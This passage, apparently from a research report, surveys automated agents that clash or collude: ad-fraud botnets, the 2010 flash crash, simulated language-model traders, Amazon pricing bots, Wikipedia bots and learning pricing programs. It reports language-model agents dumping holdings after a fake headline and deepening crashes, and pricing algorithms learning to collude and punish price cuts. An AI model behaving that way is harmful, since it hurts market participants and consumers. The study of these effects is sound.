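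White Ops estimated in 2016 that Methbot was faking up to 400 million video views a day and costing advertisers up to $5 million a day, according to Business Insider's *An ad fraud scam called 'Methbot' has allegedly been costing online advertisers*. The criminal case put victims' payments at a little over $7 million for the whole scheme, or about $8,500 a day on average. White Ops's estimate works out at 1.25 cents per fake view, which would be accurate only if advertisers had paid for nearly all of the views. Prosecutors may have counted only the losses they could prove, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredfold.

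3ve, pronounced "Eve", consisted of three connected operations. The first ran browsers in data centres and sent their traffic through computers infected with Miuref or through hijacked company IP addresses. The second used the Kovter botnet, which had about 700,000 infected PCs at any one time. Each PC used a hidden browser to visit counterfeit pages. The third hid its traffic behind IP addresses in other data centres. At its peak, 3ve offered advertising space between 3 billion and 12 billion times a day. Google and White Ops caution that more offers did not necessarily mean more sales.

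The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* alleges that businesses paid more than $29 million for advertisements in one scheme that used the Kovter botnet between December 2015 and October 2018. The scheme used more than 1.7 million computers in total. This works out to about $17 per computer, roughly 85 times the highest price that TDL4's operators had paid for an infection a few years earlier. The comparison is rough because intermediaries kept part of the money, but it suggests why an operator would make an effort to keep control of an infected machine.

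### Competition through budgets and filters

Two fraud operations can compete even if their programs never run on the same computer. If an advertiser has $1,000 left to spend that day, every fake view that one operation sells leaves less money for the other. This effect was probably small. Even with 12 billion offers a day, 3ve made up only a small percentage of the whole market, so it probably took most of its sales from honest publishers.

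The operations influenced each other more strongly through filters. Google and White Ops first noticed 3ve, then a small and ordinary-looking operation, while assessing the damage from Methbot. White Ops had published Methbot's internet addresses and its list of counterfeit sites because it saw no other way to shut the operation down. 3ve later drew attention by growing, and the two companies began to investigate it together when its offers reached billions a day.

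A filter that buyers adopt because of one fraud operation also affects others that use the same trick. More than 80% of 3ve's offers in early 2018 came from sellers that the publishers had not authorised in their ads.txt files. If every buyer had enforced those files, 3ve would have lost these offers, and smaller fraudsters who counterfeited the same sites would have lost theirs. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and make the pattern useless. In advertising fraud, a careless operator can make a trick useless for more careful ones as well.

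The same can happen on a single computer. Prosecutors alleged that the operators of the Kovter scheme checked whether security companies had flagged an infected PC for fraud. A second fraud program on that PC could get the PC's address flagged and reduce what the first one earned. This would give an operator another reason to want sole possession, but I infer that from how the filters work, and investigators did not observe it.

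There is little direct evidence of one advertising-fraud program attacking another. The nearest example in Google and White Ops' analysis is that 3ve's hidden browsers blocked scripts that some websites used to mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. Mining makes a PC slow, hot and noisy, which could have led its owner to find the malware. Blocking these scripts, which were part of the web pages, did no harm to any other program on the PC. Kovter's software updates would have kept out malware of every kind, and nothing suggests that they were aimed at other fraud programs in particular.

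It is unclear which of these operations were rivals. Prosecutors named Sergey Ovsyannikov as a participant in both Methbot and the Kovter scheme. Kovter and Miuref seemed to be competing for the same hacked websites in December 2014, but each later supplied computers to a part of 3ve.

### Who decided to attack, and how the rivalries ended

People decided on every attack described here before the software carried it out, but it is less certain which people. Softpedia's *SpyEye Masterminds Get 15, Respectively 9 Years in Jail* credits the routine that removed Zeus to Panin's partner, Hamza Bendelladj, although Panin was SpyEye's main developer. Each buyer then chose whether to turn the routine on, so the decision to attack was partly the buyer's. A buyer might have wanted a victim's passwords to himself without caring which kit sold better.

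The sellers seem to have treated "Kill Zeus" as ordinary competition. When Malware Intelligence asked Panin whether the people behind Zeus were angry about it, he said no, and agreed that it was because they were making so much money anyway. He had an interest in appearing unworried, but the handover eight months later makes his answer more believable.

Panin also predicted that malware would soon carry its own antivirus software. In his design, a program would submit every file set to start automatically on a PC to an online scanning service and delete any that the service recognised as malicious. It could therefore remove malware that its author had never heard of, whereas TDL4, a year later, still used a fixed list of rivals. The scan results would have determined which files were deleted, but a person would still have decided that the program should remove other malware.

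Police action ended the businesses, in some cases after the rivalry was already over. Officers arrested Bendelladj in Thailand in January 2013 and Panin at an Atlanta airport that July, according to Dark Reading's *SpyEye Creators Sentenced To Long Prison Terms*. By then the contest with Zeus had been over for more than two years. Bogachev was still at large when KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported on the two men's sentences.

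The arrests and the technical shutdown of 3ve happened at about the same time. After Malaysian police arrested Ovsyannikov in October 2018, the FBI took control of 31 internet domains and redirected their traffic, so infected computers could no longer reach the operators. Offers of advertising space from the Kovter part of 3ve fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Bulgarian police arrested Zhukov that November, nearly two years after Methbot had stopped. In 2021, a US court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

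The group that had developed Kovter was active again by 2019. Trend Micro's *New Fileless Botnet Novter Distributed by KovCoreG Malvertising Campaign* describes the group's new malware, which could block an antivirus program's internet connection and send other traffic through the victim's PC. Trend Micro thought the group was sending traffic this way for a new click-fraud operation.

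## Trading algorithms in flash crashes, 2010 to 2026

Unlike SpyEye, which someone had programmed to remove Zeus, the trading algorithms in the crash of 6 May 2010 had no instructions to harm each other. That afternoon the main US share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Traders call such a steep, short fall a flash crash. This one is probably the best-documented feedback loop between automated programs, yet researchers still disagree about what started it.

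### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The fall began in Chicago with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. The CFTC and the SEC, the US regulator for shares, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary.

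Investors had been nervous about Greek government debt since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the offers to buy in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would use up a bigger share of them than usual.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). The company used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, it had made another sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more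 than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the 75,000 sold on 6 May.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose algorithms buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrage programs also bought E-minis while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that tracks it. These trades helped keep prices in the two markets in line, but also spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

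Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while the mutual fund's algorithm continued to sell. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes. Too few long-term investors were buying, and the high-frequency traders began to pass contracts rapidly back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The whole market was trading about 3,900 contracts a second, about 40 times the average for the previous three days reported in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017).

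High-frequency traders bought contracts rapidly but kept hardly any of them. The waiting offers to buy fell below 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), described how sales of only 1,100 contracts pushed the price down 12.75 index points, more than 1%, in about half a second.

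At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini began to recover, followed by SPY. The mutual fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. So its selling did not push prices down when there were plenty of buyers.

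Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had stopped trading. With no serious offers to buy, some sell orders went through at placeholder prices as low as a cent, which firms post only to meet a duty to quote a price. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled them all after the market closed.

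### A seller that speeds up with the market

The mutual fund's algorithm set its selling speed by trading volume alone. This often works because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers, but it fails when algorithms are reselling the same contracts to each other.

Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves (the figures are invented), and a new seller sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. In its first minute it sells 900 contracts. If long-term investors buy all of them directly, the total volume is 10,900, so it sells 981 in the next minute. Its rate soon settles at 989 contracts a minute.

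Now suppose fast traders step in between, and each contract changes hands ten times before a long-term investor buys it. The first 900 contracts then add 9,000 to the volume. This brings total volume to 19,000, so the seller sells 1,710 contracts in the next minute.

| Minute | Sold, without resales | Total volume, without resales | Sold, with resales | Total volume, with resales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
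| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

By the fifth minute, the seller sells nearly four times as fast as it would without the resales, although long-term investors are not looking to buy more contracts than before.

If V is the volume in one minute and each contract changes hands n times, the volume in the next minute is 10,000 + 0.09nV. As long as 0.09n is less than 1, the volume approaches 10,000/(1 − 0.09n). For n = 10, this is 100,000 contracts a minute, 9,000 of them sold by the seller. For n = 12, 0.09n is 1.08, so the volume keeps growing until the seller runs out of contracts or something interrupts trading.

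The example leaves out the price. In a real market, faster selling also pushes the price down, which may deter other buyers. The regulators found that the fund's algorithm did sell faster as volume rose. But E-minis are interchangeable, so nobody can trace how often the fund's own contracts changed hands or calculate the true value of n.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators said that a large automated sale that ignored price hit a market with few buyers, and that other algorithms' reactions made the fall worse. CME objected in a statement (reproduced on the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010) that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way.

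Comparing the sale with total volume is misleading, because so much of that volume came from fast traders who held contracts only briefly. A more useful comparison is with the trading of investors who kept what they bought or sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers among these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net and the buyers bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The mutual fund sold 35,000, which was less than half of the selling but enough to account for the gap. This doesn't prove that there would have been no crash without the fund, since some of the other sellers may have sold only because prices were falling.

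Kirilenko and colleagues examined why the fast traders did not absorb the mutual fund's sale. They had records of every trade in the E-mini from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts, and picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days. To absorb the sale, the groups would have needed to hold several times as many contracts as usual.

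The researchers also compared changes in these holdings with changes in price, second by second. During the fall, this relationship differed significantly from that of the previous three days for the Market Makers, but not for the High Frequency Traders. A malfunction or a sudden change of strategy by the fastest traders is therefore an unlikely cause. Someone who inspected their trading on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash, even though it did no harm that day.

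This explains why the market could not absorb the sale, but not why long-term buyers and arbitrage programs did not buy more. The records contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who cancelled offers to buy. The study is also not independent support for the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

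*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that the links between markets broke. Arbitrage programs normally connect a seller in Chicago with buyers of shares in New York. If these programs stop, the seller has to find buyers only in Chicago. Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports that prices in different markets drifted apart shortly before the crash. The shares for which arbitrage failed first also crashed first. At the widest gap, E-minis were on sale for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. Arbitrage programs would normally have taken that profit at once.

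Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the broken links cost the mutual fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4–5.6% of the value of its sale. Their account explains how a sale that was small relative to the whole US stock market could overwhelm one part of it, and why the E-mini recovered more slowly than SPY. In *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) likewise found that the extreme price moves can be explained partly by trading being split among many venues.

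Menkveld and Yueshen do not establish why arbitrage broke down, and they call their evidence "suggestive". Arbitrage firms told the regulators that they had been buying E-minis and selling shares during the steep fall. Arbitrage could still have broken down if the firms were trading too little to keep prices together. The fall could also have partly caused the breakdown, because arbitrage is riskier when prices change between one trade and the next.

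### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His program placed large offers to sell E-minis above the market price and kept moving them so that they would rarely trade. Other traders might see the large supply and expect the price to fall.

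According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and those orders made up 20–29% of all waiting offers to sell. The criminal complaint, in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, puts his profit that day at about $879,000.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had already spent four months in jail (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). His admissions don't establish how much his manipulation contributed to the crash, and people were still debating this when he was sentenced (BloombergQuint,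 *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*).

The timing weakens the case that Sarao was the main cause. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, so they could have contributed only by making the market more fragile beforehand, for example by discouraging buyers. The government's expert, Terrence Hendershott, argued similarly in a passage quoted in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. He wrote that the program had contributed to imbalances in the order book and to the conditions that regulators linked to the shortage of buyers.

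Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao caused the crash, using order-book data accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found that imbalances among orders far from the current price, where Sarao placed his, had little or no relationship with later price changes. They judged it highly unlikely that he was the cause and found that the mutual fund's sale fits the data better. They could not rule out that some algorithm reacted to those distant orders, because trading firms keep their programs secret. But Sarao manipulated the price on at least 11 other days without a comparable crash.

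The mutual fund's sale is the best-supported trigger, but it needed unusual conditions to have such an effect. These conditions are hard to identify in advance. On 9 August 2011, the market was also nervous, and CME handled more messages than on any earlier day. Aldrich and colleagues show that the E-mini's price followed a path that afternoon similar to the one on the day of the crash, but without the sudden plunge.

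### Thousands of smaller price jumps

Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price jumps that were over before a person could react. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), they counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in individual US shares between January 2006 and February 2011, about 14 per trading day. They counted a crash or spike only if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds.

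The sizes of jumps lasting less than roughly a second followed a different statistical pattern from those of longer jumps. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that machines were trading without humans at these speeds. In their explanation, many algorithms share a few strategies, so many of them can suddenly trade in the same direction. They described the result as an ecology of competing machines, some of them predatory.

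They inferred this ecology from prices, without seeing which programs had traded. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon had already proposed a different explanation, based on the rules for orders, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). US exchanges normally may not carry out a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing. An intermarket sweep order removes this check, because its sender takes responsibility for trading at the better prices elsewhere. A large sweep order can use up many price levels on one exchange at once, so ten price falls in a row may come from a single seller, with no other program reacting.

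Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), used Nasdaq data that identified high-frequency traders. They found that these traders usually bought when others were selling heavily, which softened sharp moves in single shares. When several shares moved sharply at once, however, their net trading added to the pressure. The study measured moves over ten seconds, so it does not directly test the claim about shorter jumps. There is good evidence that sudden jumps were common, but much less evidence that competing algorithms caused most of them.

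### The Treasury market in 2014 and cryptocurrencies in 2025

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the price of ten-year US government bonds shot up and fell back. Their yield, which falls when the price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A 2015 joint staff report by five US agencies found no single cause. A feedback loop between algorithms may have contributed, but there was no obvious equivalent of the mutual fund's sale in 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the 2010 crash had seemed like an isolated event until then.

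President Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods triggered a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025. Many traders had borrowed to make larger bets. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to hold $10,000 of a currency loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls by 10%. The exchange's program therefore sells the holding before the loss reaches the lender's money. That sale can push the price down far enough for the program to sell the next trader's holding.

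The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of forced closures within 24 hours. The programs that made these closures followed known rules that protected lenders, so the loop is much easier to explain than the one in 2010. The cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared way to pause trading.

### Language-model traders

Language-model agents could create a similar loop without being programmed to sell. An agent that sees a falling price may conclude that other traders know something, and sell too. Its sale lowers the price that the next agent sees. The agents don't need to exchange messages or even know about each other.

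Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, traded a single holding, then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same kinds of decisions. In the simulation, a crash about as large as the one in 2010 lowered prices by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices fall deepened the same crash to 17.3%, although nobody had attacked the agents or given them false news.

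False news had an even more reliable effect. All three models sold their whole holding after one fake headline, and did so again after a real hoax from 2000, a fake press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. With 400 agents in the simulated market, a fake headline caused a crash in every run, because each agent sold everything in one order and the orders arrived at nearly the same time. The agents could therefore cause a crash without reacting to each other.

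A simulation cannot show how likely this is in a real market. The likelihood depends largely on how much the agents hold compared with everyone else and how similarly they behave. Wang and Saxena cite the broker Robinhood's figure of more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, but these agents do not all own the same shares. Using different models may reduce the risk less than hoped. In another simulation they cite, language-model traders that read the same misleading commentary made similar pricing mistakes, and more capable models behaved more alike.

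### Do trading pauses work?

A pause in trading can interrupt a feedback loop. The E-mini's safeguard is designed for cascades of loss-limiting orders. In 2010, it stopped trading for five seconds if such a cascade would have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction, much as in the batch auctions that some economists recommend as a way to curb speed races.

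The E-mini's recovery began almost immediately after the pause. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to provide the missing offers, and the regulators also considered it effective. However, CME was praising its own safeguard, and we can't know what would have happened without it. Aldrich and colleagues point to a change in the data feed at about the same time. Reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later, so traders may have been looking at outdated prices. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, and the feed began to label these reports as late. The labels could have restored traders' confidence, though Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

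Trading firms' own pauses had a much worse effect that day. Many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. The systems worked as intended, but many stopped at once and withdrew their offers to buy while other people's sell orders kept arriving. As a result, Accenture's shares traded at one cent. A pause by the exchange stops buyers and sellers together, but a firm's own pause removes only that firm, leaving everyone else with fewer partners to trade with.

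Regulators responded by extending pauses to individual shares. In May 2010, the SEC's chair described a plan to stop trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. The SEC approved it that June. US exchanges later adopted Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a permitted price range and can start a pause.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this system triggered no pauses in 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other measures prevented the headline crashes and kept the 2010-sized crash from deepening. One was an automatic freeze on an agent's orders that did not wait for the language model to respond, and the other was a fixed loss limit that the model did not control. Wang and Saxena found no such freeze in the 15 academic trading-agent designs they reviewed.

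The simulated agents did harm by selling, so freezing them helped. In a real market, similar agents might also make many of the offers to buy. If they all froze at once, they could leave other sellers without buyers, as the trading firms' pauses did in 2010.

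## Bots that clashed or colluded without being told to, 2011 to 2026

In the 2010 crash, trading programs reacted to each other and drove prices down within minutes. A year later, two booksellers' pricing programs drove a price up in a similar way, through a feedback loop that could continue without any sales.

### A book for $23.7 million

The biologist Michael Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

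Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. After n rounds, a price that started at P had become:

P × 1.2684^n

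Starting from $100, the price passes $23 million after 52 rounds, or about seven and a half weeks at one round a day. The formula also fits the prices Eisen saw. On the second day, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57 for the book, and eight more rounds bring that to within $50 of its peak on 18 April, $23,698,655.93.

The stability of such a pair of rules depends only on the product of the two multipliers. Prices fall if the product is below 1, stay constant if it is exactly 1, and grow exponentially if it is above 1.

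| First seller's multiplier | Second seller's multiplier | Product | $100 after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9801 | $35.16 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.9996 | $97.94 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 | $100 |
| 0.9983 | 1.01 | 1.0083 | $153.56 |
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.2684 | $23.4 million |

Each seller's rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to charge slightly less than its rival. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if it got an order, so it had to charge well above profnath's price. Bordeebook had a long record of good reviews, so it could hope that a cautious buyer would pay the extra.

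A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, probably because somebody had noticed it. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's, so bordeebook was still using the same rule. The rising prices did little damage because buyers could ignore the two new copies and order a used one for $35.54, but in the 2010 crash, people's sell orders went through at the absurd prices.

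### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers write bots for Wikipedia to fix links, correct spelling or remove vandalism. The bots all serve the same encyclopedia, yet they often undo each other's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often this happened in 13 language editions, mostly between 2001 and 2010. The study identified 1,549 bots and looked for reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article.

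Over the ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans about three times. German bots averaged 24 such reverts and Portuguese bots 185. Because bots make far more edits than people, these averages exaggerate how prone they were to conflict. On the English Wikipedia, reverts between bots made up 0.2% of edits, compared with 7.9% for reverts between people. Portuguese and German bots were also closer on this measure, at 0.6% and 0.4%.

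Other results looked more like fighting. When one English-language bot reverted another, the second also reverted the first in 46% of cases, compared with 9% for pairs of people. Reverts were typically a month apart, so an exchange could go on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to help could end up in continuous disagreement, and suggested that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions. The researchers believed that this conflict ended after 2013, when Wikidata, a shared database, took over the links.

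In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker doubted that most reverts between bots were conflicts. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. They collected reverts between bots in seven languages up to 2016, including 561,936 in articles, and examined what the bots were doing.

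One of their examples is the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor changed the spacing in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated an old address so that it led straight to the new title. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back. A second bot, DarknessBot, updated the old address again and so restored exactly what Xqbot had replaced. This counts as a revert in the data, but both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and only the two human editors disagreed about the spacing.

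Link maintenance of this kind made up 95.8% of the reverts. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit, and 93.9% received no answer from the other bot on the same article. The last figure differs from the 46% that Tsvetkova and colleagues found because they counted reverts anywhere in the encyclopedia. Two bots that tidy up after thousands of renamed articles will probably each revert the other somewhere, even if they never do so on the same article.

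Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflict. The lower figure counts only pairs of bots that repeatedly reverted each other on one page with less than 180 days between edit and revert, so it would leave out slower disputes. Even 4% is far less than the widespread fighting described in news reports on the first study.

Some of the fights were real, though. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot, which ran every month or two, shortened them, and Mathbot's next update put the long form back. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, although the two developers did not fundamentally disagree about what their bots should do. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots made 41 reverts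 on one article in four days.

People had already found and settled every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined. Wikipedia makes this fairly easy because a bot needs approval for each task, its edits are public, its owner has to answer complaints, and any administrator can block it. Even so, the Mathbot clash, which was harmless, went unnoticed for two and a half years. A clash between two companies' private programs would be harder to spot, since no outsider could look up what each program was for.

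### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Customers benefit when sellers' programs undercut each other, but programs that learn from experience may learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

In their main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products and set their prices at the same moment, over and over. Each firm's program could choose among 15 prices and knew only the two prices from the previous period. It kept a table with one row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and one column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 cells held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program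 updated the cell it had just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The discount factor δ, here 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns a profit of 0.30, and the best value in the row it reaches next is 5.20. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. This small increase makes the program a little more likely to choose that price the next time it is in the same situation. The programs chose prices at random at first, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

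Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under normal competition and 100% is the profit if the two firms acted as a single monopoly. The programs averaged 85% over 1,000 runs, and between 70% and 90% with other learning settings. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because two programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In runs where both firms had been charging 1.78, with a production cost of 1, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. Prices then rose gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level after five to seven periods. Economists call such a reaction a punishment. The punishment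 reduced the long-run profit of the firm that cut first by 3–4%, and the initial price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

Small price cuts gave even clearer evidence of punishment. After the experimenters imposed one, both programs cut their prices below the imposed price. Programs that were just drifting back to their usual prices would have raised them instead. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made punishment impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Profits also fell sharply when the programs gave little weight to the future.

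Learning programs may also end up with high prices for reasons other than punishment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews research by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggest that the programs experiment too little to discover the benefits of competing. It also covers a study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji of simulated trading programs, in which bad luck could teach a program to avoid aggressive trades, and it would then never try them often enough to correct the mistake. In the pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, however, profits tended to be highest when the programs experimented a lot, though very large amounts of experimentation eventually reduced them. These results fit punishment better, because more experimentation should lower prices if too little of it were the whole explanation. The trading results may have a different cause.

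The main weakness of the experiment is its length. In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before the end, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, but that training would carry over only partly. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible maximum. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the original time.

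Real markets also have more sellers, who come and go. The extra profit was 64% of the maximum with three firms and 56% with four. When one competitor entered and left at random, the extra profit dropped below 60%, and undercutting became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Differences between the firms mattered less. The extra profit was still 71% of the maximum when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's.

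### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database. Software that sets petrol prices with machine learning became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel.

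No public record lists which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set prices, as two of them explain in a summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four behaviors changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

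Comparing stations that used the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might adopt it just when its margins were about to rise for another reason. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for the brand's decision to support it. A brand's support should affect whether a station adopts the software, but should have little to do with local conditions at that station.

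On this basis, the software raised margins by about 15%. Stations with no nearby competitor had no such gain, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, not just by predicting demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so if a station earned a hypothetical 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would cost drivers about 3 cents a litre.

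The size of the increase in margins is less certain than the conditions under which it occurred. In an earlier working paper, Assad reported an increase of 9% overall and 28% in areas with two stations that had both adopted the software. But in both versions, competitors' margins rose only when every station in a small market used it.

The stations' behaviour also resembled the punishments in the laboratory. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If a station expects its rival to match a cut within minutes, it has little reason to make one, because the lower price will win it hardly any customers.

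The study can't show whether the programs learned this separately. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so neighbouring stations may have been running the same program. Clark and Ershov note that a shared program could coordinate prices directly if it collected data from all its customers. In more than 20 lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023, US renters accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords do this. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the petrol brands or their software suppliers.

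Pricing software does not always raise prices. Fisher (2025) summarises the arguments of the software's defenders, including evidence that it can bring rents down faster in a recession. In some theoretical models, better forecasts make a cartel less stable, because a member that expects high demand has more to gain from secretly undercutting the others.

### Resetting prices and Project Nessie

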